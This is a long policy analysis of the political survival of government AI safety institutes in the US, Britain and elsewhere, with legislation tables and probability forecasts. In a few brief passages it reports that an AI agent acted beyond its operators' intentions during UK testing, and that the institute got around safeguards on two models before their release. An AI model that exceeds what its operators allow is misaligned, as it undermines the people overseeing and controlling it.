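AI companies depend on the centre much less than grant recipients or licence holders depend on other agencies. A company that lost contact with the centre could still sell its models, and no company needs the centre's approval to release one. The public is no more likely to organise to defend the centre than to defend other agencies that prevent harm. The centre therefore has influential supporters, but no client group that would suffer badly if it closed.

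The centre has support from both parties in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort to write it into law. In January 2026 he said it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency". Kratsios agreed that giving the centre a statute was important to the administration's AI plans.

In July Kratsios also told the House Science Committee that the centre could benefit from more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry. The administration had stopped the centre from publishing its assessments the month before, so an administration can evidently support government testing without supporting independent publication.

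### Three proposals for a statute

Three proposals from 2026 would give the centre a legal basis.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte, with bipartisan support | Todd Young (Republican) and Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Progress | Unanimous committee approval in June | Reintroduced in February | Published for comment in June |
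| Money authorised each year | $20 million, 2027–2032 | No figure in the sponsors' announcement | $100 million, 2027–2029 |
| Location | NIST, with an optional study of moving it | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Main work | Security evaluations and support for voluntary standards | Voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations | Voluntary standards, evaluations and licensing of private auditors |

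The Senate bill closely follows the administration's priorities. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) describes the new version as reflecting Trump's AI plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre. Cantwell's sponsorship suggests that at least some Democrats will accept the new mission in return for establishing the centre in law.

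The Great American AI Act was the most ambitious proposal, and it met opposition early. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the bill would also have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models. Most Democrats found that restriction too broad, according to Transformer, and the sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

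H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte considers its $20 million a year insufficient and proposed $100 million in committee, but withdrew the amendment. The Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, which House rules do not let such a bill exceed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger figure. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would still have to appropriate it separately.

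The bill's 16 June text, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give the centre legal existence and let it hire up to 15 technical experts outside normal civil service pay rules. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the centre's budget and goals. The White House would have to include the centre's director in discussions between agencies on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This would give the centre a legal route to the president's advisers without moving its staff to the White House.

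The bill would do less to protect the centre's independence. The commerce secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so an administration could repeat what happened to Burns. The director would have to publish the centre's standards but could keep evaluations private. The Economic Research Service's experience suggests that reports the law does not require are the first to suffer. Requiring the director to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would make the June 2026 decision harder to repeat.

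The bill would also stop the centre from publishing a developer's information without the developer's consent, and stop any American government body from using that information to regulate the developer's related activities. Companies share sensitive models voluntarily, and these rules may persuade them to do so. But the rules would also make the centre's findings less useful to anyone trying to hold the companies to account. The bill would give the centre no regulatory powers of its own.

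The section of the bill creating the centre would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in early 2027, that section would lapse in early 2032, during the term of whoever wins the 2028 presidential election. The centre would then lose its statutory protection unless Congress passed a new law, which opponents could block. The executive branch might still keep the centre open, as it does now.

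### The defence bill and the new Congress

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. Supporters could try to attach one to the annual defence bill, since Congress passed the AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend as part of an earlier defence bill. The House had passed its version of the 2027 bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed in July (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In November, members of Congress were pressing to add restrictions on AI chip exports to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills that could supply the wording for these restrictions, none of which would codify the centre.

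Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. They take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. If all their senators vote together, they will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and eleven to override a veto.

The new House majority includes many of the centre's strongest supporters, but Lewis's measure of turnover would wrongly count it as unfriendly to the centre, because Republicans controlled the House when the Biden administration created the centre in 2023. These supporters could use the appropriation to set a minimum budget for the centre or require it to publish its work. Trump could reject those terms only by vetoing money for other agencies too.

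The new Congress might also replace the centre with something larger. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's plan to build on the existing arrangement by having NIST lead the testing of AI models. A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would instead pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, wants an independent safety agency. The centre's supporters could therefore end it by creating a new agency that absorbs its staff and work, as happened to some New Deal agencies.

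Whether the parties will keep cooperating is less clear. Three House members, two Democrats and a Republican, have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. But according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a wider safety bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. Obernolte is also the main Republican advocate of a statute for the centre, so a lasting split between them could make the statute harder to pass.

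## AI institutes in the United Kingdom and other countries

The British AI Security Institute has no founding statute either, but it has survived a change of governing party, a change of prime minister within the new party, and the abolition of its parent department. South Korea, Japan, Canada and the European Union have set up similar bodies with different legal foundations, and most have faced milder political changes.

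### The British institute's first change of party

In 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on advanced AI, with £100 million in funding and the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister calls it the first body of its kind in the world (Narayan, 2026). Its job was to study the most advanced systems, work with developers before release, and give ministers independent evidence. Ministers created it by administrative decision inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so a later government could close it the same way.

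Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. James and colleagues' findings on British executive agencies would have suggested that the change of party put it in some danger, but Labour wanted a stronger institute than the one it had inherited. In opposition, Peter Kyle had wanted a law to make AI companies share their safety tests with the government. As science secretary, he said in November 2024 that planned legislation would turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

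### From "Safety" to "Security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. The same announcement said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, the kind of narrowing that a security label makes easier.

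The institute also gained formal partners in the security services. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and agreed to assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In October 2025 GCHQ's former AI chief, Adam Beaumont, became the institute's interim director, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported.

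The institute's partners can defend it inside government, but they could also take over its work. A minister who wanted to close it could send the cyber testing to the National Cyber Security Centre and the weapons research to the defence laboratory, and claim that nothing important had been lost. The independent scrutiny of AI companies would be harder to reassign, because neither organisation exists mainly to provide it.

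### A new prime minister and a new department

Keir Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026, and Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced him as prime minister on 20 July. Burnham removed Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as the minister in charge of DSIT the previous September. Kyle had served about fourteen months and Kendall about ten, which is short even for British cabinet ministers.

Burnham then broke up DSIT, which Sunak had founded three years earlier. He divided its functions among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government for the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, already the junior minister for AI, remained responsible for AI, including the institute, and gained the right to attend Cabinet (The Straits Times, *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*).

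Even a favourable move can damage an organisation. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, and the former government adviser Matt Clifford called the break-up of DSIT "a big mistake" (Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer and member of the House of Lords, expected the new arrangements to take twelve months to settle, or about three generations of frontier models.

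There is little evidence yet of such damage. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists. But that figure is a round minimum, so it could still be true after many departures, and it leaves out other staff.

The institute's leadership has changed more visibly. Jade Leung, who had helped build its research programme, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By then the director was Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI. A Labour government had put a former Conservative adviser in charge, so the institute's leadership does not belong clearly to either party. However, no statute gives its directors fixed terms,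 and a less friendly government could replace them.

The move also brought the institute closer to the prime minister. On 29 November, de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Prime Minister's Office published it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

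The UK institute published its warning at a time when the US AI centre could not publish its model assessments. But the warning helped Burnham's case for an international agreement on AI, which he wanted when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A finding that embarrassed the government would be better evidence of the institute's independence. The institute did publish its investigation of an incident in its own testing, in which an AI agent had acted beyond what its operators intended. It stopped the relevant work and tightened its controls, and ministers did not use the incident to cut the institute back.

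### Money and supporters

The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. At that rate, the money would last a little over three and a half years. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million as part of its budget plans, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would pay for almost two more years at current spending, or let the institute grow.

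Plans of this length help with hiring, but they do not bind a new government. The institute's large budget reflects how much the present government values it, and a later government could cut that budget without repealing any law.

The institute's supporters include AI researchers, some of whom receive its grants, and politicians outside the governing party. When the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld a new model from the institute, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). The institute itself has been slower to build support among legislators. On 7 September the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested almost two months earlier had been confirmed only that week.

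Developers give the institute their models voluntarily and are free to stop. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 12 October the institute was testing the latest generation of models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan admitted that a country reliant on other people's technology could not assume that any arrangement was permanent. The institute could therefore lose much of its output even if it kept its staff, budget and political support at home.

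### Plans for a British statute

By October 2026 Labour had not passed the law that Kyle had described two years earlier. The nearest opportunity was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen the protection of essential services. Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Another peer, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on two Anthropic models before their launch, and that the company had released one of them anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches.

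On 19 October the government instead proposed an amendment to help it investigate how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow later (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new clause that would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

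Such a power could make the institute more useful without making it more likely to survive. If Parliament gives the power to ministers, they can have the institute carry out the tests and later give the work to another body. A law that named the institute and gave it its own duties would force a hostile government to return to Parliament to remove them, although a British government with a majority could usually repeal the law.

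*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) supports the case for a statute with the example of early child labour laws, which it says achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The inspectors had legal authority to enter mills, whereas the institute tests models by agreement.

Enforcement powers would make an AI institute more politically vulnerable. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies that now share their models voluntarily might resist an institute that could block a launch, and they would then have a reason to lobby the next government against it. A statute that protected the institute's existence and its right to publish, but left licensing to another body, would avoid most of that problem.

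### South Korea

Yoon Suk-yeol's conservative government opened South Korea's AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory, and its first director was Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security. Six days after the opening, Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly soon overturned the declaration and impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidency in June.

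The Assembly had meanwhile passed the AI Basic Act, almost unanimously, on 26 December 2024. Article 12 says that the science minister may operate an AI safety institute. It lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate them, and allows the government to fund it. This makes the institute more secure than the British one, because its role is written into law. But because the article says "may", a minister could close the institute without repealing the Act, and probably without breaching any duty under it.

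The Act accounts for little of the institute's survival so far. It took effect on 22 January 2026, more than seven months after Lee became president, and the institute had continued throughout. Officials knew the Act would soon give them legal authority to run the institute, so closing it would have made little sense. Lee's party, which had held a majority in the Assembly since 2020, had also helped give the institute its legal basis by voting for the Act before Lee became president.

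### Japan and Canada

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, when Fumio Kishida was prime minister. Its first director was Akiko Murakami, the head of data at an insurance company. The institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that the economy ministry supervises, and several other ministries take part in the institute's work. The agency has its own statute, but the institute does not. Japan's 2025 AI law created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister but did not give the institute a statutory basis.

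Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida as prime minister in October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba a year later. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party. The governing coalition changed under Takaichi, when the party's long-standing partner Komeito left and the Japan Innovation Party agreed to support her, but the Liberal Democratic Party, which had created the institute, still led the government.

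Justin Trudeau's government launched Canada's AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the federal industry department, with C$50 million planned over five years. Some of its research runs through CIFAR, a research charity, and some through the National Research Council, a government laboratory whose projects can include cybersecurity. Funding outside researchers may create supporters who would notice a cut, but the institute has little money to share, since its planned budget averages C$10 million a year.

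Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, as Canada's prime minister in March 2025, won an election the next month, and appointed the country's first minister for AI. Canada's AI safety institute depends on executive decisions, so a government of another party could end it without a new law.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office by its own decision in early 2024. Later that year the EU adopted the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising developers of general-purpose AI models and requires it to assign that work to the AI Office. Unlike the national institutes, the office helps enforce binding rules, and the Commission can fine companies that break them.

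No single national government can repeal the regulation. The Commission would have to propose the change, the European Parliament would have to approve it, and so would at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. This is the strongest legal protection of any body discussed here, but it protects the office's duties better than its capacity to carry them out. The office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal personality or board. The Commission's leaders could move its staff or give its work a low priority, and the regulation sets no minimum number of experts. The office's money comes from the EU budget, which follows a seven-year plan but still needs annual approval.

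The European Commission that took office in December 2024 had many new members but the same president, Ursula von der Leyen. Parties share power across the EU's institutions, so even a change of president would not be like an opposition party taking power in the United Kingdom or South Korea.

### Which cases test party turnover

| | UK | South Korea | Japan | Canada | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
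| Founded | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision, then a law permitting it | Executive decision | Executive decision | Commission decision; duties in a regulation |
| Parent | Cabinet Office, formerly DSIT | State-funded research laboratory | Public technology agency | Industry department | European Commission |
| Funding | Multi-year plans, annual votes | State budget, through the laboratory | State budget, through the agency | Five-year plan, annual votes | Seven-year plan, annual votes |
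| Security role | Close ties to defence, police and cyber agencies | Mainly civilian research | Mainly civilian; parent also works on cybersecurity | Mainly civilian; some cybersecurity research | Supervises systemic risks; national security is outside the regulation |
| Political change since founding | New party in 2024, new prime minister in 2026 | New president's party in 2025 | New prime ministers in 2024 and 2025 | New prime minister in 2025 | New Commission in 2024, same president |
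| Test of party turnover? | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, for the presidency only | No | No | No |

The British handover of 2024 is the clearest test outside the United States, because the party that created the institute lost both the government and its Commons majority. The Korean case is a partial test, since the Assembly's majority stayed the same. Burnham's arrival and the changes in Japan and Canada test only whether an institute can survive new leaders from the party that founded or kept it. In both Britain and Korea, the incoming party already supported government work on AI safety, so neither case shows how an institute would fare under a party that had campaigned to close it.

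## Predicting whether an AI institute will survive a change of government

No AI institute has yet faced a new government that campaigned to close it, so any forecast of how one would fare has to rely on evidence from other agencies. Making such a forecast takes five steps.

1. Choose the outcome to forecast: the institute's name, functions, capacity or independence.
2. Choose a group of comparable agencies.
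3. Find the group's base rate, the number of endings per hundred agency-years.
4. Adjust the rate for whatever makes the institute different, such as a hostile government or a statute.
5. Give a range as well as a single figure, and say what would change it.

Whether an institute keeps its name is the least useful outcome to predict. The US centre has had three names in three years, and Roll Call reports that the House bill to establish it in law would add a fourth, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. In the forecasts below, an institute ends when no separate unit of government has both its evaluators and its tasks. A merger therefore counts as an ending, but a new name or a move to another department does not. An institute counts as hollowed out if its output falls and it loses at least a quarter of its core staff within two years, the same staffing threshold used earlier.

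If agencies end at a yearly rate *r*, the chance that one lasts *t* years is e<sup>−rt</sup>. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 3%. The chance of lasting four years is then e<sup>−0.12</sup>, or about 89%. If a hostile government multiplies the rate by 1.5, *r* becomes 4.5% and the chance falls to about 84%. This 50% increase in the rate lowers the chance of survival by only about five percentage points because the rate was low to begin with.

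### Base rates from real agencies

The table applies the same formula to groups of agencies that researchers have studied.

| Group | Endings per 100 agency-years | Chance of lasting four years |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman's bureaus, 1923–1973 | 0.3 | 99% |
| New Deal organisations, whole period | 2.5 | 90% |
| Lewis's American agencies, 1946–1997 | 3.8 | 86% |
| New Deal organisations, first five years only | 7.2 | 75% |
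| British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | 7.4 | 74% |

The choice of comparison group changes the estimate more than most later adjustments do. Kaufman's figure is too low for a new institute because his bureaus had already survived their early years. The rate for young New Deal bodies may be too high, since Roosevelt founded many of them to deal with an emergency that passed. Lewis's agencies are a reasonable starting point for the US centre, and the British bodies are a reasonable one for the British institute.

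An average like Lewis's already includes years under unfriendly presidents, so multiplying it by his estimate for an unfriendly president would count some of that effect twice. His agencies had an unfriendly president in 46% of the years he observed. If such a president raises the rate by 68%, an average of 3.8 endings per hundred agency-years implies about 2.9 under a friendly president and 4.9 under an unfriendly one. The same reasoning applies to statutes. About 42% of agencies had one, and having one roughly halved the risk in Lewis's models.

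| Chance of lasting four years | Friendly president | Unfriendly president |
|---|---|---|
| With a statute | 93% | 89% |
| Without a statute | 86% | 78% |

These figures are approximate, because they treat the two factors as independent and ignore the agency's age.

### Forecasts for the American and British institutes

The US centre belongs in the bottom right corner of that table, with a 22% chance of ending within four years. For the British institute, the average of 7.4 is probably too high, because nearly half of Greasley and Hanretty's observations are of advisory bodies. Executive bodies ended at a rate 46% lower than advisory ones. If the other bodies in the data ended at the same rate as executive ones, that rate would be about 5.2, which gives the institute a 19% chance of ending within four years.

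The probabilities in the next table are judgements, not figures from any study. They are based on those two calculations and adjusted for the institutes' current circumstances.

| Judgement | US centre, January 2029 | US centre, January 2031 | UK institute, January 2029 | UK institute, January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has ended as a separate organisation | 20% | 35% | 10% | 25% |
| Exists but is hollowed out | 35% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
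| Exists in working order | 45% | 35% | 80% | 55% |

Most of the endings in the first row would be mergers or replacements. The chance that the government's testing of AI models also stops is much lower, perhaps 5% by 2031 in the United States and 4% in Britain.

The American figures are higher than the base rate because the centre is young and several people with power over it want to rearrange it. The White House has been drawing the centre's officials closer, and some Democrats want a larger agency. In November 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models for review before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, would review them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the bill passed, the centre could no longer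 claim to be the government's main tester, although the Commerce Department would write the regulations.

The British institute has more money than the American one and better access to ministers. Britain must hold its next general election by 2029, and the institute's risk of ending rises after that. A defensible range for the chance of ending by 2031 is 15% to 55% for the American institute and 10% to 45% for the British one.

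Transformer reached a similar view of the US centre in July 2026, writing that the centre "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined". That fits a low chance of closure and a high chance of hollowing out, though Transformer gave no probabilities. The 20% estimate for January 2029 is somewhat more pessimistic about the organisation, mainly because the White House plan and the NSA bill came after Transformer's article.

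### A statute or a larger budget

If statutes protect agencies as much as Lewis estimates, a statute would cut the centre's chance of ending by 2031 from 35% to about 19%. The reduction may be smaller under a statute like the House bill, which would let the president replace the director and would set no minimum number of staff.

The evidence on budgets is less consistent. Lewis also ran his models with the logarithm of each agency's first budget. If he used natural logarithms, a first budget ten times as large was associated with a hazard only about 7% lower, with a 95% interval from about 18% lower to 7% higher. But in the 2017 study of independent agencies, those with the smallest budgets ended at three times the rate of the rest. If the centre had $100 million a year, its chance of ending would be anywhere from 13% to 33%, based on these two studies.

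The next table gives judgements for January 2031, assuming that Congress actually appropriates the money every year.

| | Has ended | Hollowed out | In working order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statute, $10 million | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Statute, $10 million | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| No statute, $100 million | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Statute, $100 million | 15% | 25% | 60% |

On these figures, a statute mostly causes the centre to be hollowed out where it would otherwise have been ended. A larger budget does more to keep the centre working well. At $10 million, losing a handful of evaluators could end a whole line of research, and the centre can't easily match industry pay. A budget of $100 million would be slightly larger than the British institute's, which is enough for it to employ more than three times as many people as the American one, according to Transformer. However, a Congress willing to spend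 $100 million a year on the centre would probably defend it in other ways too, so some of the apparent effect of money in the table may come from that support.

The administration's own request falls between the two amounts. In April the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million for 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $5 million of the increase was for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Two months later the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre could therefore gain capacity and lose independence at the same time.

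### What the theories would have predicted in January 2025

The events of 2025 and 2026 provide cases with known outcomes for checking the method. For the US institute, Lewis's measure of turnover changed in three ways when Trump took office: the president was now unfriendly (+51%), the government was unified (+75%) and the president was a Republican (+46%). Together these multiply the hazard by about 3.9. The institute therefore looked more at risk than other agencies, but it was still more likely to survive than not. Even if the whole increase applied to the average rate of 3.8% a year, which probably overstates the danger, it would have had a 74% chance of lasting two years.

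The theories also made predictions about other agencies.

| Explanation | Reasonable expectation in January 2025 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | USAID and the Education Department are safer than the AI institute | Both kept their founding laws, but USAID stopped operating and the department lost about half its staff |
| Protection from dismissal | Federal Trade Commission members serve out their terms | Trump dismissed two, and the Supreme Court agreed that he could |
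| Separate funding | The consumer bureau keeps its money | It did, with help from judges, but began almost no public enforcement cases in a year |
| Clientele | USAID is exposed; AmeriCorps and public broadcasting are safer | Right about the first two, wrong about broadcasting |
| Security mission | The cybersecurity agency keeps its capacity | It lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025 |

The theories predicted fairly well whether agencies would still exist in law, but predicted badly whether they could still do their work. This is the main reason to forecast hollowing out separately. The check is easier to pass than a real forecast, because anyone who already knows the outcome can choose the version of a theory that fits.

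The AI institute's survival suggests another change to the method. Lewis treats every president from the other party as an opponent, but both Trump's officials and Labour wanted the testing they inherited to continue. An incoming government's statements about the work are probably a better guide than which party founded the institute. A forecast for 2029 would therefore start with the winning candidates' plans for AI testing, then turn to the coefficients.

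### How far the comparison holds

Research on agency survival fits AI institutes poorly, partly because most studies cover whole agencies, while the American and British institutes are small units inside larger bodies. Lewis left out very small offices and research bodies as large as the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The head of a parent body can merge a small unit with another without leaving much trace in public records, which suggests a higher risk than the studies report. But a small unit can also be moved easily and outlive its parent, as the British institute did when Burnham broke up the science department. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

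Units like these also share their parents' budget problems. Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026) reports that the House committee's bill would cut a group of science agencies that includes NIST, the centre's parent, by 31% overall. It says the final cuts will probably be smaller. If the centre's $10 million budget fell by the same 31%, the centre would have $6.9 million, even though nobody had voted to weaken AI testing.

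Multiplying the effects of overlapping factors can also make an agency look safer than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has a yearly risk of 8%, and that a statute, a large budget and strong allies are each associated with half the risk. Applying all three reductions gives a yearly risk of 1%, or a 96% chance of lasting four years. But if the allies won the agency both its statute and its budget, all three may reflect the same support. The true risk could then be close to 4%, and the chance of lasting four years 85%. Adjusting for one or two factors is safer than multiplying the effects of every factor a study reports.

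The AI institutes' record is too short to show how often they end. The bodies in the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU have existed for a combined total of about 16 years, and none has ended. At Lewis's average rate, there would be a better than even chance of seeing no endings in that time. Even at 19 endings per hundred years of operation, the chance would be about one in twenty. The record is therefore compatible with rates far higher than any in the studies above.

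The law has also changed, though *Trump v. Slaughter* has little direct effect on institutes whose directors never had protection from dismissal. The greater uncertainty is whether courts will stop a president from dismantling an agency that Congress created, so the forecasts above treat a statute as slightly less protective than Lewis does.

A serious AI incident could outweigh all of these factors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until a frightening event prompts Congress to act. The estimated 35% chance that the US centre ends by 2031 is based on a 40% chance of an incident serious enough to make the government reorganise its AI work. If that happens, the centre has a 50% chance of ending, mostly by merging into a larger body. Otherwise, its chance of ending is 25%. The weighted average is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35%.

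Britain's budget of October 2026 shows how fear of AI can both help an institute and create rivals for it. The government announced the AI security funding after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents, and two days after websites around the world shut down because of flaws that AI had found in a programming language (The Straits Times). According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), AI security received more than £415 million, of which the AI Security Institute got £120 million, less than a third. Much of the rest went to other projects, including a biosecurity laboratory and a centre for finding software vulnerabilities, both of which could eventually claim parts of the institute's work.

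The same page offers some evidence that the institute has a clientele. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked in its budget submission for more money for the institute, and called the increase "a welcome win". Its members would presumably object to closing the institute, though probably less strongly than if they depended on it for income.

### What to check in 2027 and 2029

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that the old one has not passed will lapse, so the centre's supporters may have to start again. Trump's task force on AI is due to report around the end of the month, but its charter allows its work to be extended or moved elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The next president takes office in January 2029, and Britain must hold a general election by August 2029.

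| When | What to check | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Task force's recommendations | A defined role for the US centre | Testing moves to the NSA or the White House |
| 2027 | US appropriation | At least $20 million reserved for the centre | Less than $10 million, or no amount reserved |
| 2027 | Legislation | A statute that requires publication | No new bill, or one that gives the work to another body |
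| 2027–2028 | Developers' safety reports | They credit the centre with finding flaws | They credit only the British institute |
| 2027–2028 | British access to new models | Testing before every major release | Companies repeatedly withhold models |
| After January 2029 | New president's first budget and choice of director | Steady money and a technical director | A long vacancy or a plan to merge the centre |
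| After the next British election | Multi-year funding | The new government renews it | Money runs out around 2030 |

Developers' safety reports are especially useful because a government cannot easily stop companies from publishing them. In July 2026, Transformer found that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several flaws discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the US centre. The US centre may have found fewer, or its findings may just have stayed private.

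A single outcome would rarely refute these forecasts. A merger of the US centre into another body by January 2029 would not be very surprising, because the forecast gives the centre a 20% chance of ending by then. A closure that also ended government testing of AI models by that date would be much stronger evidence that the method had missed something important. Forecasters can score each probability by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, counting an ending as 1 and survival as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The 20% forecast would score 0.04 if the centre survived and 0.64 if it ended. Two institutes are too few for an average score to mean much, so it would help to make the same forecasts for the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Canada.
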